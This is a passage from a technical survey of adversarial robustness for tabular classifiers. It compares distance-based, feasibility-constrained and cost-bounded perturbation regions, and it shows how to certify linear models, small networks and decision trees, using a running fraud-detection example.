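The fourth way uses the covariance matrix Σ of the data, which records how much each column varies and how the columns move together. Choosing Ω so that ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹ turns the ℓ2 version into the Mahalanobis distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). It counts a change as larger if it goes against the usual pattern. For two columns with the same standard deviation s and a correlation of c, the squared distance of a change (a, g) is

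(a² + g² − 2c·a·g) / (s²(1 − c²)).

Suppose that older accounts tend to make larger payments, with s = 0.2 and c = 0.8. The fraudster wants a smaller payment from an older account, with a = −0.06 and g = 0.15. The formula gives this change a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.68. A change that raises both columns, with a = 0.06 and g = 0.15, has the same ℓ2 length but a Mahalanobis distance of only about 0.90.

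Erdemir and colleagues show that, if the data are normally distributed, limiting this distance keeps the altered rows consistent with real ones. This is a reason to expect such attacks to look natural, but a weaker reason to exclude attacks that exceed the limit, because a correlation among past customers doesn't stop a fraudster from sending a small payment from an old account. The limits based on importance raise a similar doubt, because they are widest for the columns where a change would affect the class most, and those are not necessarily the columns an attacker can easily alter.

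The experiments trained neural networks on altered rows from each kind of region and then attacked them with methods that others had developed. Only the harmful class attacked. The datasets were

- EMBER, with 2,381 columns describing 800,000 Windows programs,
- 110,841 PDF files with 135 columns,
- German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants, and
- 41,354 rows from Twitter with 31 columns, for detecting spammers.

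Erdemir and colleagues matched the average ℓ2 size of the changes in training, so that no method had a larger budget. They tested the PDF classifiers with the EvadeML attack, which adds, removes and swaps objects in the actual documents. A network with ordinary training detected 11.1% of the altered malware. Training on an ordinary ball raised this to 87.4%, and training on a Mahalanobis region, with Σ taken from the harmless files, raised it to 92.9%. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99.5% with ordinary training, 97.6% with the ball and 97.8% with the Mahalanobis region.

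On the Windows programs, all the non-uniform regions did better than the ordinary ball, and the Mahalanobis region based on harmless files usually came closest to the experts' choice of columns. All the non-uniform regions also beat the ordinary ball on the loan data, but that test had only 155 altered applications and left out the categorical columns without a natural order, which reduced the 20 columns to 12.

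The largest differences were on Twitter. With training changes of average size 1, the network trained on the ordinary ball detected 33.0% of spammers altered by FGSM, an attack that takes a single step in the direction that raises the model's error. The Mahalanobis version detected 79.9%. FGSM moves all columns equally, so it doesn't favour the non-uniform Mahalanobis method.

Erdemir and colleagues also tried to certify 1,000 spammers with ε = 0.3, and report these shares:

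| Region used in training | Certified over the ordinary ball | Certified over the Mahalanobis region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ball | 34.7% | 80.2% |
| Mahalanobis region | 43.0% | 81.3% |

They conclude that non-uniform limits give better certification. Comparing the networks over the same region supports a modest version of this, since the network trained on the Mahalanobis region gets more certificates over either region. Comparing one network's results across the two regions is less informative, because ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.3 and ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ 0.3 are different sets of rows, and a smaller set is easier to certify. In the fraud example with s = 0.2, a Mahalanobis radius of 0.3 would let the amount change by at most 0.06, while the ordinary ball would allow a change of up to 0.3.

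### Why categorical columns don't fit in a norm ball

In one-hot coordinates, the payment x becomes (0.46, 0.35, 1, 0), where the last two numbers are the indicators for emulator and phone. The ℓ∞ ball around x with ε = 0.1 contains (0.46, 0.35, 0.9, 0.1), which represents no device. It contains no payment from a phone, because changing the device moves both indicators by 1. Allowing that change requires ε ≥ 1, and the ball then no longer limits the numeric columns, since the amount and the account age can take any value between 0 and 1.

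The other norms have trouble too. Compare a change of device with the largest possible change in the payment, from $0 to $1,000:

| Norm | Change of device | Change from $0 to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, counting indicators | 2 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 |

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) note in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that a small ℓ2 radius rules out almost every change of category, while a radius large enough to include one permits disproportionate changes elsewhere in the row. They instead train a neural network that maps numeric and categorical columns into one continuous space, make small changes there, and translate the result back into a row with actual categories. The meaning of "small" then depends on the network, and translating x into the space and back may not return exactly x, even when nothing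 is changed. He and colleagues find that the method depends critically on how accurately the network reconstructs rows.

A certificate over the ball with ε = 0.1 is still valid, but it doesn't cover any change of device, though a reader who sees "device" among the columns could easily assume it does. The impossible rows can also cause false alarms in a verifier, as in the earlier example of a row with no device.

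For attacks, impossible rows inflate the apparent damage. Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the predicted classes, against their intrusion detector. It changed 81.8% of predictions when it could set the indicators for protocol and connection state to any value, and 42.9% when they converted its output to valid categories. The first figure overstates the model's failure rate over valid rows because it counts rows that can't occur. The second is probably too low, because the conversion happened after the attack had finished and could reverse changes that had fooled the model. A2PM, the attack suited to tables, did far more damage.

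Discounting invalid rows afterwards doesn't solve this. Silva and colleagues' tool gives less weight to altered rows that are too far from the originals, and this weighting cut the 81.8% to 0.12%. But when they used only the unrestricted attacks, the tool scored the detector 83 out of 100, "very robust". They present this result as a warning about testing with unsuitable attacks.

### Counting changes of category

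The usual remedy is to measure the two kinds of column separately. Horváth and colleagues limit the numeric columns with an ℓp radius and the categorical ones with a count:

P(x) = all rows z whose numeric columns lie within rp of x's and which differ from x in at most r0 categorical columns.

The count refers to the original columns, so replacing the emulator with a phone counts as one change, and the region never includes a fraction of a device. It contains one copy of the numeric ball for each permitted combination of categories. A classifier is stable over the region if it assigns every point in every copy the same class as x. With three categorical columns of four categories each, r0 = 1 gives 10 copies and r0 = 2 gives 37.

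For the fraud detector, r0 = 1 gives two copies. In the emulator copy, the radii are the ones derived above. In the phone copy, lowering the amount by 0.06 is enough:

| Norm on the numeric columns | r* with the device fixed | r* with one change of device |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| ℓ2 | 0.162 | 0.06 |
| ℓ1 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

The norms now give the same distance because the smallest successful attack changes only one numeric column. This time the fraudster can also reach that minimum distance, with a payment of exactly $400. Allowing one change of device therefore reduces the ℓ∞ radius by 60%, from $150 and 150 days to $60 and 60 days.

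Counting changes of category treats them all alike. A list of allowed switches is more precise because it specifies which categories the attacker can reach from each one. A bank's list might allow a fraudster to replace an emulator with a phone the bank has never seen before, but not with the customer's own phone. GROOT's directional limits carry over to such a list, because the list can allow a switch from A to B but not from B to A.

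The two kinds of change can also be added into one total, but this requires deciding how much a change of category counts relative to a numeric change. Silva and colleagues add the Euclidean distance over the scaled numeric columns to the number of indicators that differ, so each change of category adds 2. Their tool counts an altered row in full if its total is no more than a threshold, which is 2 for each categorical column plus the absolute medians of the numeric columns. In their test, with two columns of each kind, the threshold was about 4.03. Nearly all of it comes from the categorical columns, but an attack that leaves those alone can use the full 4.03 on the numeric columns. If the numeric columns ran from 0 to 1, the threshold would not limit such an attack, because two rows can differ by at most 1.41 across two such columns. Setting a separate limit for each kind of change avoids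 this problem. If an attacker really does face a single limit, each change needs to be measured by the money or effort it takes.

### A single radius applied to network traffic

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these choices affect the interpretation of a result. Raj and colleagues trained three models on 1.23 million records of traffic between internet-connected devices. "Categorical" in the title refers to categories of intrusion, such as reconnaissance and brute force, rather than categorical columns, although some of the 30 input columns are categorical. Raj and colleagues replaced the protocol and the flow identifier with integers, standardised the columns, and applied attacks within an ℓ∞ ball.

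The study used FGSM, which takes one step, and PGD, which takes 40 smaller steps and returns to the ball of allowed changes after each one. A random forest has no usable gradient, so the study attacked it with rows altered to fool one of the neural networks, a stack of six fully connected layers. The other network was an LSTM, a design intended for sequences.

| Model | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
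|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

The forest was the most accurate model before the attack and by far the least accurate at ε = 0.01. Its accuracy fell to 26.8%, about what a detector would get by labelling every test row benign. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to the forest's thresholds, which a tiny change in the input can cross, and recommend the six-layer network.

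Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the forest is weak over the ball that Raj and colleagues chose, but the networks' figures don't prove that the networks are robust. The forest's accuracy under attack rises slightly when ε grows from 0.01 to 0.1. True robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so the borrowed attack evidently doesn't find the forest's worst rows. Raj and colleagues also list a score called CLEVER under "certified robustness metrics", but they compute it as the average distance between rows of the same class and acknowledge that it provides no guarantee.

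The ball may not describe what an attacker can do, because the same ε allows different kinds of change in different columns. Raj and colleagues call ε = 0.01 a change of 1% of the normalised range, but in standardised columns it is 1% of a standard deviation. That might be a small delay in packet timings, but for a protocol coded as 0, 1 or 2 it produces a value between protocols, like the fractional devices in a one-hot ball. For flow identifiers, the size of the change depends on how many there are. If a million identifiers had consecutive numbers and appeared equally often, 0.01 standard deviations would span almost 2,900 of them.

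Raj and colleagues are inconsistent about how realistic the altered rows are. They first describe the changes as modest adjustments that an attacker could plausibly make, though they note that some may not correspond to possible traffic. In their limitations, they write that all the FGSM and PGD attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples". If so, the drop from 99.98% to 26.8% shows how the forest performs over an ℓ∞ ball, but not how many working intrusions could get past it.

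## Regions defined by what an attacker can do and afford

A region based on distance can misdescribe an attacker in two ways. It can include rows that could never occur, like the broken network packets in Raj and colleagues' tests. It can also treat two changes of the same size as equal, even if one costs a fraudster nothing and the other hundreds of dollars. Feasibility rules remove the impossible rows, and prices measure each change by what it takes to carry out.

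### Three kinds of feasibility rule

A feasible row is one that could occur, because it obeys the rules of the domain. In their review of 53 attack studies, Dyrmishi and colleagues sort these rules into three kinds and count how many studies apply each:

| Kind of rule | What it determines | Example | Usual way to enforce it | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutability | Which columns can change | A patient's blood group stays the same | Leave those columns alone | 33 |
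| Structure | Which values are valid | Age is a whole number from 0 to 120 | Round or clip the altered value | 38 |
| Dependency | How columns constrain each other | Total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt | Repair the other columns, or build the rule into the search | 28 |

Only 13 studies apply all three kinds. Eight ignore feasibility altogether, and one leaves it for future work.

Whether an attacker can change a column often depends on the cost. The review counts a column as immutable if it is fixed by nature, such as a date of birth, or if it would be too expensive for an attacker to alter. A bank that treats account age as fixed may be assuming that nobody will pay for an older account.

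Studies enforce dependencies between columns less often than any other kind of constraint, probably because dependencies are the hardest to handle. If total debt has to equal the sum of two other columns, almost every row in a box around a loan application is impossible, because a box lets the three columns vary independently. Nineteen studies enforce such rules explicitly, mostly by moving an altered row back to a valid one. Thirteen rely on models that learn to generate realistic rows, and some studies do both. These models are a weak safeguard. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99% of the rows from such models broke the rules.

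Someone also has to find the rules. Fourteen studies wrote them by hand from knowledge of the domain, and five extracted them automatically from data. Either way the list may be wrong, and for a certificate it matters a lot in which direction. Write B for a box or ball around x and F for the set of feasible rows. The perturbation region is then

P(x) = all rows that are in both B and F.

If the bank omits a real rule, F is too large. A certificate for this larger region still covers everything the attacker can do, but the verifier may fail to find one. If the bank adds a false rule, F is too small, and the certificate does not cover some rows that the attacker can reach. Extracting rules automatically can cause this second error, because a pattern that held for every past customer may not hold for a future fraudster.

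### A payment limit for phones

Suppose the bank accepts payments from phones only up to $300. A row whose device is a phone is feasible only if its scaled amount is at most 0.30. The fraudster starts from x = (0.46, 0.35, emulator) and can change the device and each numeric column, the latter by up to ε = 0.10.

Without the payment limit, the detector is unstable at x. The box contains the row (0.36, 0.35, phone), which scores −1.5 + 1 − 1 = −1.5, so the detector clears it. But this row is a $360 payment from a phone, which the bank would refuse.

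The limit excludes every row in the box that has a phone, because the amount can't fall below 0.36. The remaining rows all have an emulator, and the earlier certificate for changes of up to 0.10 covers them. The detector is therefore both stable and robust at x.

A verifier that doesn't enforce the limit would return (0.36, 0.35, phone), a false alarm like the earlier row with no device. Discarding that row wouldn't prove stability, because the region might still contain a feasible counterexample.

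The limit also changes the minimal perturbation. To use a phone, the fraudster now has to lower the amount by 0.16, to $300. Keeping the emulator takes the same changes as before, a fall of 0.06 in the amount and a rise of just over 0.15 in the account age. The smaller of the two distances is r*:

| Norm on the numeric columns | r* without the limit | r* with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.06 | 0.15 |
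| ℓ2 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| ℓ1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

This one rule more than doubles r* under each norm, with no change to the detector. That holds only if the bank refuses phone payments above $300. If $300 is just the largest phone payment in the training table, the fraudster can still send $360.

### Rewriting rules that share a budget

Feasibility rules describe the rows an attacker may end up with. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *Treant*, instead describe the moves an attacker can make and let the moves generate the region. Their attacker has a list of rewriting rules and a budget K. Each rule names one column and has three further parts:

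- a precondition [a, b], the interval in which the column's current value must lie,
- a magnitude [δl, δu], the interval from which the attacker picks an amount to add, and
- a cost k, which the attacker pays each time.

The attacker can use the rules in any order and as often as they like, as long as the total cost is at most K. P(x) is the set of all rows the attacker can produce this way.

For the fraud detector, the rules might be these:

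| Column | Precondition | Change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | At least $10 | Lower it by up to $10 | $5 |
| Account age | At most 500 days | Raise it by up to 500 days | $60 |
| Device | Emulator | Switch to a phone | $20 |

With a budget of $45, the fraudster can't afford an older account. If they keep the emulator, they can use the first rule nine times and lower the payment to $370. If they switch to a phone, the remaining $25 lets them lower it to $410. If we ignore the phone limit, P(x) consists of emulator payments from $370 to $460 and phone payments from $410 to $460, all from a 350-day-old account. P(x) isn't a box, because the range of the amount depends on the device. None of these rows evades the detector, so it is stable. With $50, the fraudster can switch to a phone and use the first rule six times, which lowers the payment to $400, and the detector clears it.

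Like GROOT's limits, the rules can fix a column or let its value change in only one direction. Unlike those limits, a rule can also stop applying partway through an attack, because its precondition must hold at each move. For example, if a rule lets the attacker add a year to a person's age only while it is 40 or less, the attacker can't raise a 38-year-old's age past 41, whatever the budget.

Some familiar regions fit this format. If every column has a rule that costs 1 and allows any change, a budget of 3 produces the ℓ0 ball of radius 3. An ℓ∞ ball doesn't fit so neatly, because a budget large enough to move ten columns once each also allows one column to be moved ten times. The phone limit doesn't fit either, because it involves both the amount and the device, and a precondition refers only to the column that the rule changes.

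TREANT trains trees against such an attacker. For each candidate split, it separates the training rows that always go left or always go right from those the attacker can send either way, and it chooses the leaf values for the worst case. It also constrains later splits so that they don't allow a better attack than the one already accounted for in training. Calzavara and colleagues report that TREANT improved ROC-AUC under the strongest attacker by roughly 10% to 20% over earlier methods.

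### Certificates against rewriting rules

A region generated by an attacker's moves has no simple formula that a verifier could take as input. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2020) therefore represents the attacker as a program. The program repeatedly picks a rule, checks its precondition and the remaining budget, and makes the change. It can stop at any point, and it then passes the altered row to a second program that represents the decision tree.

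Their tool, TreeCert, uses standard methods of program analysis to find limits that every altered row must obey. For the fraudster, one such limit would be 5a + 60b + 20d ≤ K, where a, b and d count the uses of each rule. TreeCert then checks which leaves a row within these limits could reach. If all of them have the correct class, the tree is robust at x. TreeCert is sound, but it is incomplete because the limits may also allow rows that the attacker can't produce. The approach works in principle for any attacker that can be written as a program, which could include a check for the phone limit. However, the experiments cover only rewriting rules and single trees.

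Calzavara and colleagues tested trees on three tables. On small enough problems they could also compute the true robust accuracy, by trying one altered row from each group that the tree can't tell apart. Converted from their error rates, the results for the smallest and largest budgets are:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Budget | True robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census: does a person earn over $50,000? | 86% | 20 | 83% | 83% |
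| | | 80 | 80% | 79% |
| House: is the price at least the median? | 90% | 10 | 88% | 88% |
| | | 40 | 82% | 81% |
| Wine: is the quality score at least 6? | 76% | 20 | 70% | 69% |
| | | 60 | 62% | 60% |

TreeCert missed at most two percentage points of true robust accuracy and always finished within an hour. On the Census data, trying the representative rows one by one took more than 12 hours once the budget reached 100.

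The budgets don't correspond to anything a real taxpayer or seller would spend. In the Census attack, a budget of 80 allows eight extra working hours or $3,200 of extra capital gains. In the House attack, 5 units add 50 square feet to the house, and another 5 add 50 square feet to the average living space of the 15 nearest houses, which few sellers could arrange at any price. Calzavara and colleagues chose the preconditions and the sizes of the changes from the distribution of the data, and they say they designed the attackers mainly to test TreeCert. The table is still good evidence about the verifier.

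### Cost in place of similarity

Kireev and colleagues argue that an attacker should be limited mainly by what a change costs, rather than by how similar the changed row is to the original. A fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and still evades the detector does far more damage than one who raises it to $201, but a definition limited to small changes would exclude the larger fraud.

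This partly revives early work on evasion from the mid-2000s, which looked for the cheapest row that would get past a classifier. Kireev and colleagues say that researchers largely dropped this approach in favour of distances after the discovery of adversarial examples for images.

Their cost function c(x, x′) gives the price of turning x into x′. It has to be zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise, but it needn't behave like a distance. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and the unit can be dollars. The cost-bounded attacker can reach every feasible row that satisfies

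c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where ε is now a sum of money. An ℓp ball is the special case in which the price of a change is its ℓp size.

In their experiments, Kireev and colleagues assume that an attack's total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each column, so all the changes share one budget. They criticise earlier work on trees for limiting each column separately, because the attacker then pays nothing extra for changing more columns. They include TREANT in this criticism, but this seems to be a mistake because all of TREANT's rules draw on the same budget.

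One reason similarity matters is that a strange-looking row may attract a human investigator. Kireev and colleagues would treat this risk as another expense, reducing the gain the attacker hopes for by the expected loss from being caught. Similarity then matters to the extent that it lowers the chance of detection.

### The price of clearing the payment

The prices in the fraud example are $5 for every $10 taken off the payment, $60 for an account older than 500 days, and $20 for a phone. Any two flipped stumps clear the payment, so there are only a few combinations to compare:

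| Changes | Cost without the phone limit | Cost with the phone limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller payment and phone | $30 + $20 = $50 | $80 + $20 = $100 |
| Smaller payment and older account | $30 + $60 = $90 | $30 + $60 = $90 |
| Older account and phone | $60 + $20 = $80 | $80 + $60 + $20 = $160 |

Changing all three costs $110 without the limit and $160 with it, so it is never the cheapest choice.

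The cheapest evasion is a $400 payment from a phone, which costs the fraudster $50. If the bank enforces the phone limit, a payment from a phone has to be $160 smaller, which costs $80 plus the price of the phone. Keeping the emulator and buying an older account is then cheaper, at $90. The detector is therefore robust at x against any fraudster with less than $50 to spend, or less than $90 with the limit.

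These two figures serve the same purpose as r* but measure distance in money, so the changes rank differently. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the account age was the main obstacle because it had to move furthest. But an account 151 days older costs the same as one 600 days older, while each further $10 reduction in the payment costs another $5.

### Budgets that depend on the payoff

A single budget for every row assumes that the attacker would spend as much to get a $10 payment through as a $1,000 one. Kireev and colleagues' second attacker cares about profit. Let g(x′) be the gain from getting x′ past the detector. The utility-bounded attacker goes ahead only if

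g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where τ is the smallest profit that makes the attack worthwhile.

Suppose that altering a row doesn't change its gain, so that g(x′) = g(x). The condition then rearranges to

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

This is again a cost limit, but the budget ε(x) = g(x) − τ varies by row. A valuable row has a large budget and therefore a large perturbation region. If g(x) is less than τ, no attack on that row is worthwhile, so P(x) contains only x.

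In the fraud example the gain does change, because a smaller payment brings in less. One can still write the condition as a budget by counting the lost gain as part of the cost:

c(x, x′) + g(x) − g(x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

Suppose the fraudster resells purchases for half their price. Lowering the payment by $10 then loses them $5, the same amount already included in the example as the cost of that change. So the gain can stay fixed at half the original payment, which is $230 for x.

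If a payment were identical to x except that its amount was $900, reducing it to $400 would cost the attacker $250. Ignoring the phone limit, the cheapest way to clear this payment would therefore be to buy an older account and a phone for $80.

| | $460 payment | $900 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $230 | $450 |
| Cheapest evasion | $50 | $80 |
| Profit from it | $180 | $370 |
| Same $60 budget for both | unstable | stable |
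| Budget if the fraudster wants at least $200 profit | $30 | $250 |
| Result with that budget | stable | unstable |

The two kinds of attacker lead to opposite conclusions on both rows. A bank that used a $60 budget would conclude that only the larger payment is safe, although that is the payment a profit-seeking fraudster would target.

### Defences against attackers with different aims

Kireev and colleagues tested both attackers on three datasets, with gains and prices that they estimated themselves:

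| Dataset | Rows | Gain | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot: is the account a bot? | Over 3,400 accounts | Number of followers | From $0.025 to $2, based on darknet prices |
| IEEE-CIS: is the payment fraudulent? | About 600,000 payments | Amount of the payment | $0.10 for the device type, $0.20 for the email domain, $20 for the card type |
| Home Credit: will the applicant repay? | About 300,000 applicants | Size of the loan | From $0.10 for the hour of the application to $10,000 for one step in improving a credit score |

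The credit score shows how far a price can be from a distance. Borrowers can sometimes raise their score by paying someone with good credit to share an account with them. Kireev and colleagues assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves a score s halfway to the maximum of 1. Raising the score from s to s′ then costs

$10,000 × log₂((1 − s) / (1 − s′)),

so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95.

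The attack searches through feasible rows by changing one column at a time, each time choosing the change that moves the classifier's score furthest in the attacker's favor per dollar. On the payments data, a budget of $10 was enough to evade undefended models on 45% of the correctly classified rows, averaged over three kinds of model. A budget of $30 raised this to 57%.

Requiring attacks to be profitable made a much larger difference on the Twitter data. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with $1,000 to spend on each account, but 22% of the time when the attacker could spend no more than the account was worth. Most evasions possible with the $1,000 budget would have lost money, at least if a follower is worth a dollar.

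Before testing any defences, Kireev and colleagues trained models with every alterable column set to zero. Such a model is stable whatever the attacker does to those columns, because it never sees the changes. No search is needed to prove it, but ignoring the columns can cost accuracy:

| Accuracy | TwitterBot | IEEE-CIS | Home Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All columns | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Alterable columns set to zero | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
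| Random guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

On the Twitter data, removing the columns barely worsens the classifier's performance, so a more elaborate defence would add little. On the other two datasets, Kireev and colleagues trained neural networks on altered rows. The cost-bounded defence gave every row the same budget during training, and the utility-bounded defence gave each row the budget g(x) − τ. To make training fast enough, they replaced the true region with a larger, simpler one in which an attacker could, for example, pay half price for half a change of device. The larger region still contains every row that the attacker can afford.

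Both defences worked fairly well against attackers with the aim they were designed to counter. Cost-bounded attackers made substantial profits only if they spent more than the defence was designed for. On the payments data, profit-seeking attackers succeeded only if they accepted a smaller profit than the τ used in training. On the loan data, training with τ = $1 million lowered the attack's success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy, though stricter settings didn't stop every attack that aimed for more than the permitted profit.

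The results differed more when the defender had misjudged the attacker's aim:

- The utility-bounded defence also helped against cost-bounded attackers on both datasets.
- The cost-bounded defence helped against profit-seeking attackers on the payments data, but with a budget of $30 it lost so much accuracy that removing the alterable columns would have been better.
- On the loan data, the cost-bounded defence barely helped against profit-seeking attackers, and with a budget of $4,000 it increased the profit that they made from some models.

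The last result fits the example of the two payments. Training with one budget for everyone puts as much effort into small loans as into large ones, and an attacker who wants a large loan can afford to spend far more than $4,000. Kireev and colleagues recommend the utility-bounded defence if the attacker's aim is unknown.

This evidence comes from attacks, so it gives upper bounds on robustness, not certificates. Across all the undefended models, the attack's evasions cost 1.8 times the minimum possible on average, and the median was no higher than the minimum. But a few cost more than 100 times the minimum, so a defended network could look safe at some rows because the attack missed a cheap evasion.

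In a further test on the payments data, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change the amount, and therefore the gain, at a cost of $1 for each $1 increase. Models with utility-bounded training were still more robust than undefended ones, but a stricter τ no longer reliably gave more protection. The researchers suspect this is because the training assumed a fixed gain.

### Does the defender need to know the attacker's costs?

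A bank can list what a fraudster might change, but it can't see what each change costs the fraudster. Kireev and colleagues partly guessed the prices in their experiments, assuming, for example, that an applicant can change their recorded family status for $1,000. A certificate that covers attacks costing up to $45 seems to mean little if nobody knows the real prices.

Kireev and colleagues reply that the defender needs only a lower bound on them. Let ĉ be the bank's estimate and c the true cost, and suppose that

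ĉ(x, x′) ≤ c(x, x′) for every x′.

Any row that the fraudster can actually reach for at most ε then also costs at most ε by the bank's estimate. The estimated region therefore contains the true one, so a certificate over the estimated region covers every row the fraudster can afford. As with a forgotten feasibility rule, a region that is too large may make the certificate harder to get but doesn't invalidate it.

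The argument is valid, but finding a lower bound on the attacker's cost is harder than it sounds. A fraudster who buys a phone for $20 and uses it for 40 payments pays 50 cents per payment, and one who already owns a phone pays nothing. Discounts can also make the estimate too high. If someone sells an old account and a phone together for $65, but their separate prices add up to $80, then $80 is not a lower bound, even though each price is correct.

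The defender also has to avoid underestimating the attacker's budget. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, a defence that assumed a $10 budget still let attackers with $1,000 make large profits. Against a profit-seeking attacker, the bank needs an upper bound on the attacker's gain and a lower bound on the profit the attacker will accept. Kireev and colleagues name the need to estimate the attacker's aim, costs, budget and gains as the main limitation of their work.

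Being cautious about all of these at once can make the region too large to be useful. If the bank assumes every change is free, the region includes every feasible row, and a detector robust at x has to flag all of them. The loss of accuracy at the $30 budget on the payments data is a milder case of the same problem.

None of this justifies going back to distances. As Kireev and colleagues point out, choosing ε for an ℓp ball also requires judging what attackers can do. A price at least has a unit, so people can compare it with evidence such as the darknet price of a stolen card.

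It also helps to keep an uncertain price as a variable. If a phone costs p dollars and there is no phone limit, the cheapest way to clear the payment x costs the smaller of $30 + p and $90, so the detector is robust against a fraudster with $45 as long as a phone costs more than $15 per payment. A fraudster who uses one $20 phone for two payments pays only $10 per payment, which is below that threshold.

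## Proving stability when each column moves independently

In a box, such as the ℓ∞ ball or the region set by GROOT's separate limits, the attacker can move every column to its worst value at once, whereas an attacker with a budget has to move some columns less in order to move others more. Certifying a single row over a box takes one line of arithmetic for a linear model, but can take more than an hour of computing for a large tree ensemble.

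### Linear models

A linear model multiplies the value zᵢ in each column by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and adds a constant. If column i can change by up to ε in either direction, its term can fall by at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker gets the full drop in every term by lowering the columns with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. The lowest score over the ℓ∞ ball is therefore

F(x) − ε‖w‖₁,

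where F(x) is the score of the original row and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This is the exact minimum as long as every column has room to move by ε.

Suppose a bank uses the score 4 × amount − 2 × age − 0.5 and flags payments that score above 0. The fraudulent payment x, with an amount of 0.46 and an age of 0.35, scores 0.64. The weights' absolute values add up to 6, so if each column can change by up to 0.10, the lowest possible score is 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04, and the model is robust at x. The lowest score reaches zero when the radius is r* = 0.64 / 6 ≈ 0.107.

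The same calculation works when each column has its own limit. If the amount can fall by at most 0.05 and the age can rise by at most 0.15, the lowest score is 0.64 − 4 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.14.

### Interval bounds through a small neural network

Neural networks apply a non-linear function between their layers, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The verifier computes interval bounds one layer at a time, starting from the box. For each unit, it finds the lowest and highest values the unit could take given the ranges of its inputs, then passes that range to the next layer.

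In this example, the network has two hidden units, the input is the payment x, and ε = 0.10, so the amount can range from 0.36 to 0.56 and the age from 0.25 to 0.45.

| Quantity | Formula | Value at x | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(2 × amount − age) | 0.57 | 0.27 to 0.87 |
| h₂ | ReLU(amount + age) | 0.81 | 0.61 to 1.01 |
| Score | h₁ − 0.5 × h₂ + 0.2 | 0.365 | −0.035 to 0.765 |

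The lower bound on the score is negative, so the verifier has to return "unknown", even though the network is stable. Both units stay positive over the whole box, so ReLU doesn't change them and the score simplifies to 1.5 × amount − 1.5 × age + 0.2. The formula for linear models then gives a minimum score of 0.365 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.065, which is positive.

The interval bound is too low because it combines values that can't occur together. h₁ reaches 0.27 only when the amount is 0.36, and h₂ reaches 1.01 only when the amount is 0.56. The problem gets worse in deeper networks because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

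One remedy is to split the box. If the verifier treats amounts up to 0.46 and amounts from 0.46 separately, the lower bounds are 0.015 and 0.165, which proves stability. But halving each of 20 columns once produces over a million pieces. In their paper on verification, Chen and colleagues cite a proof that finding r* exactly for ReLU networks is NP-complete. They note that efficient verifiers mostly replace the non-linear functions with convex approximations, which again makes the verifiers incomplete.

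### One tree

An exact answer takes little computation for a single decision tree. Chen and colleagues give each leaf a box that contains exactly the rows that reach it. The root's box has no limits, and each split tightens one side of one column's interval. Each interval has the form (l, r], which excludes l and includes r, because a value equal to the threshold goes left.

The distance from x to a leaf's box is easy to read off. In each column, the change needed is

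- 0 if x's value is already in the interval,
- the value minus r if it is too high, or
- l minus the value if it is too low.

The largest of these is the ℓ∞ distance to the leaf, and r* is the smallest distance to any leaf of another class.

Take a tree that first splits on whether the amount is at most 0.40, and then on the account age:

| Amount | Account age | Class | Change needed from x | Distance |
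|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.40 | At most 0.20 | fraud | | |
| At most 0.40 | Above 0.20 | legitimate | Lower the amount by 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Above 0.40 | At most 0.50 | fraud | None; x is here | |
| Above 0.40 | Above 0.50 | legitimate | Raise the age by just over 0.15 | 0.15 |

Two leaves would clear the payment, and the nearer one is 0.06 away, so r* = 0.06.

Storing a full box for every leaf takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of columns. Chen and colleagues reduce this to time proportional to the number of nodes by walking through the tree once with a single box in memory. At each split, they update one interval and the largest change needed so far. The computation is sound and complete.

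### Why adding the worst leaves can fail

Andriushchenko and Hein's fast bound for boosted trees adds up the worst leaf within reach in each tree. It can be far too pessimistic, as two trees with one split each are enough to show:

| | Amount at most 0.40 | Amount above 0.40 | Worst leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Tree 2 | +2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

With an amount of 0.46 and ε = 0.10, the perturbed amount can fall on either side of the 0.40 threshold, and the bound is −1.5. But no payment can score −1.5, because its amount would have to be both at most 0.40 and above 0.40. The true minimum is 0.5. This ensemble flags every payment, so r* is infinite, but the bound cannot certify x at distances of 0.06 or more.

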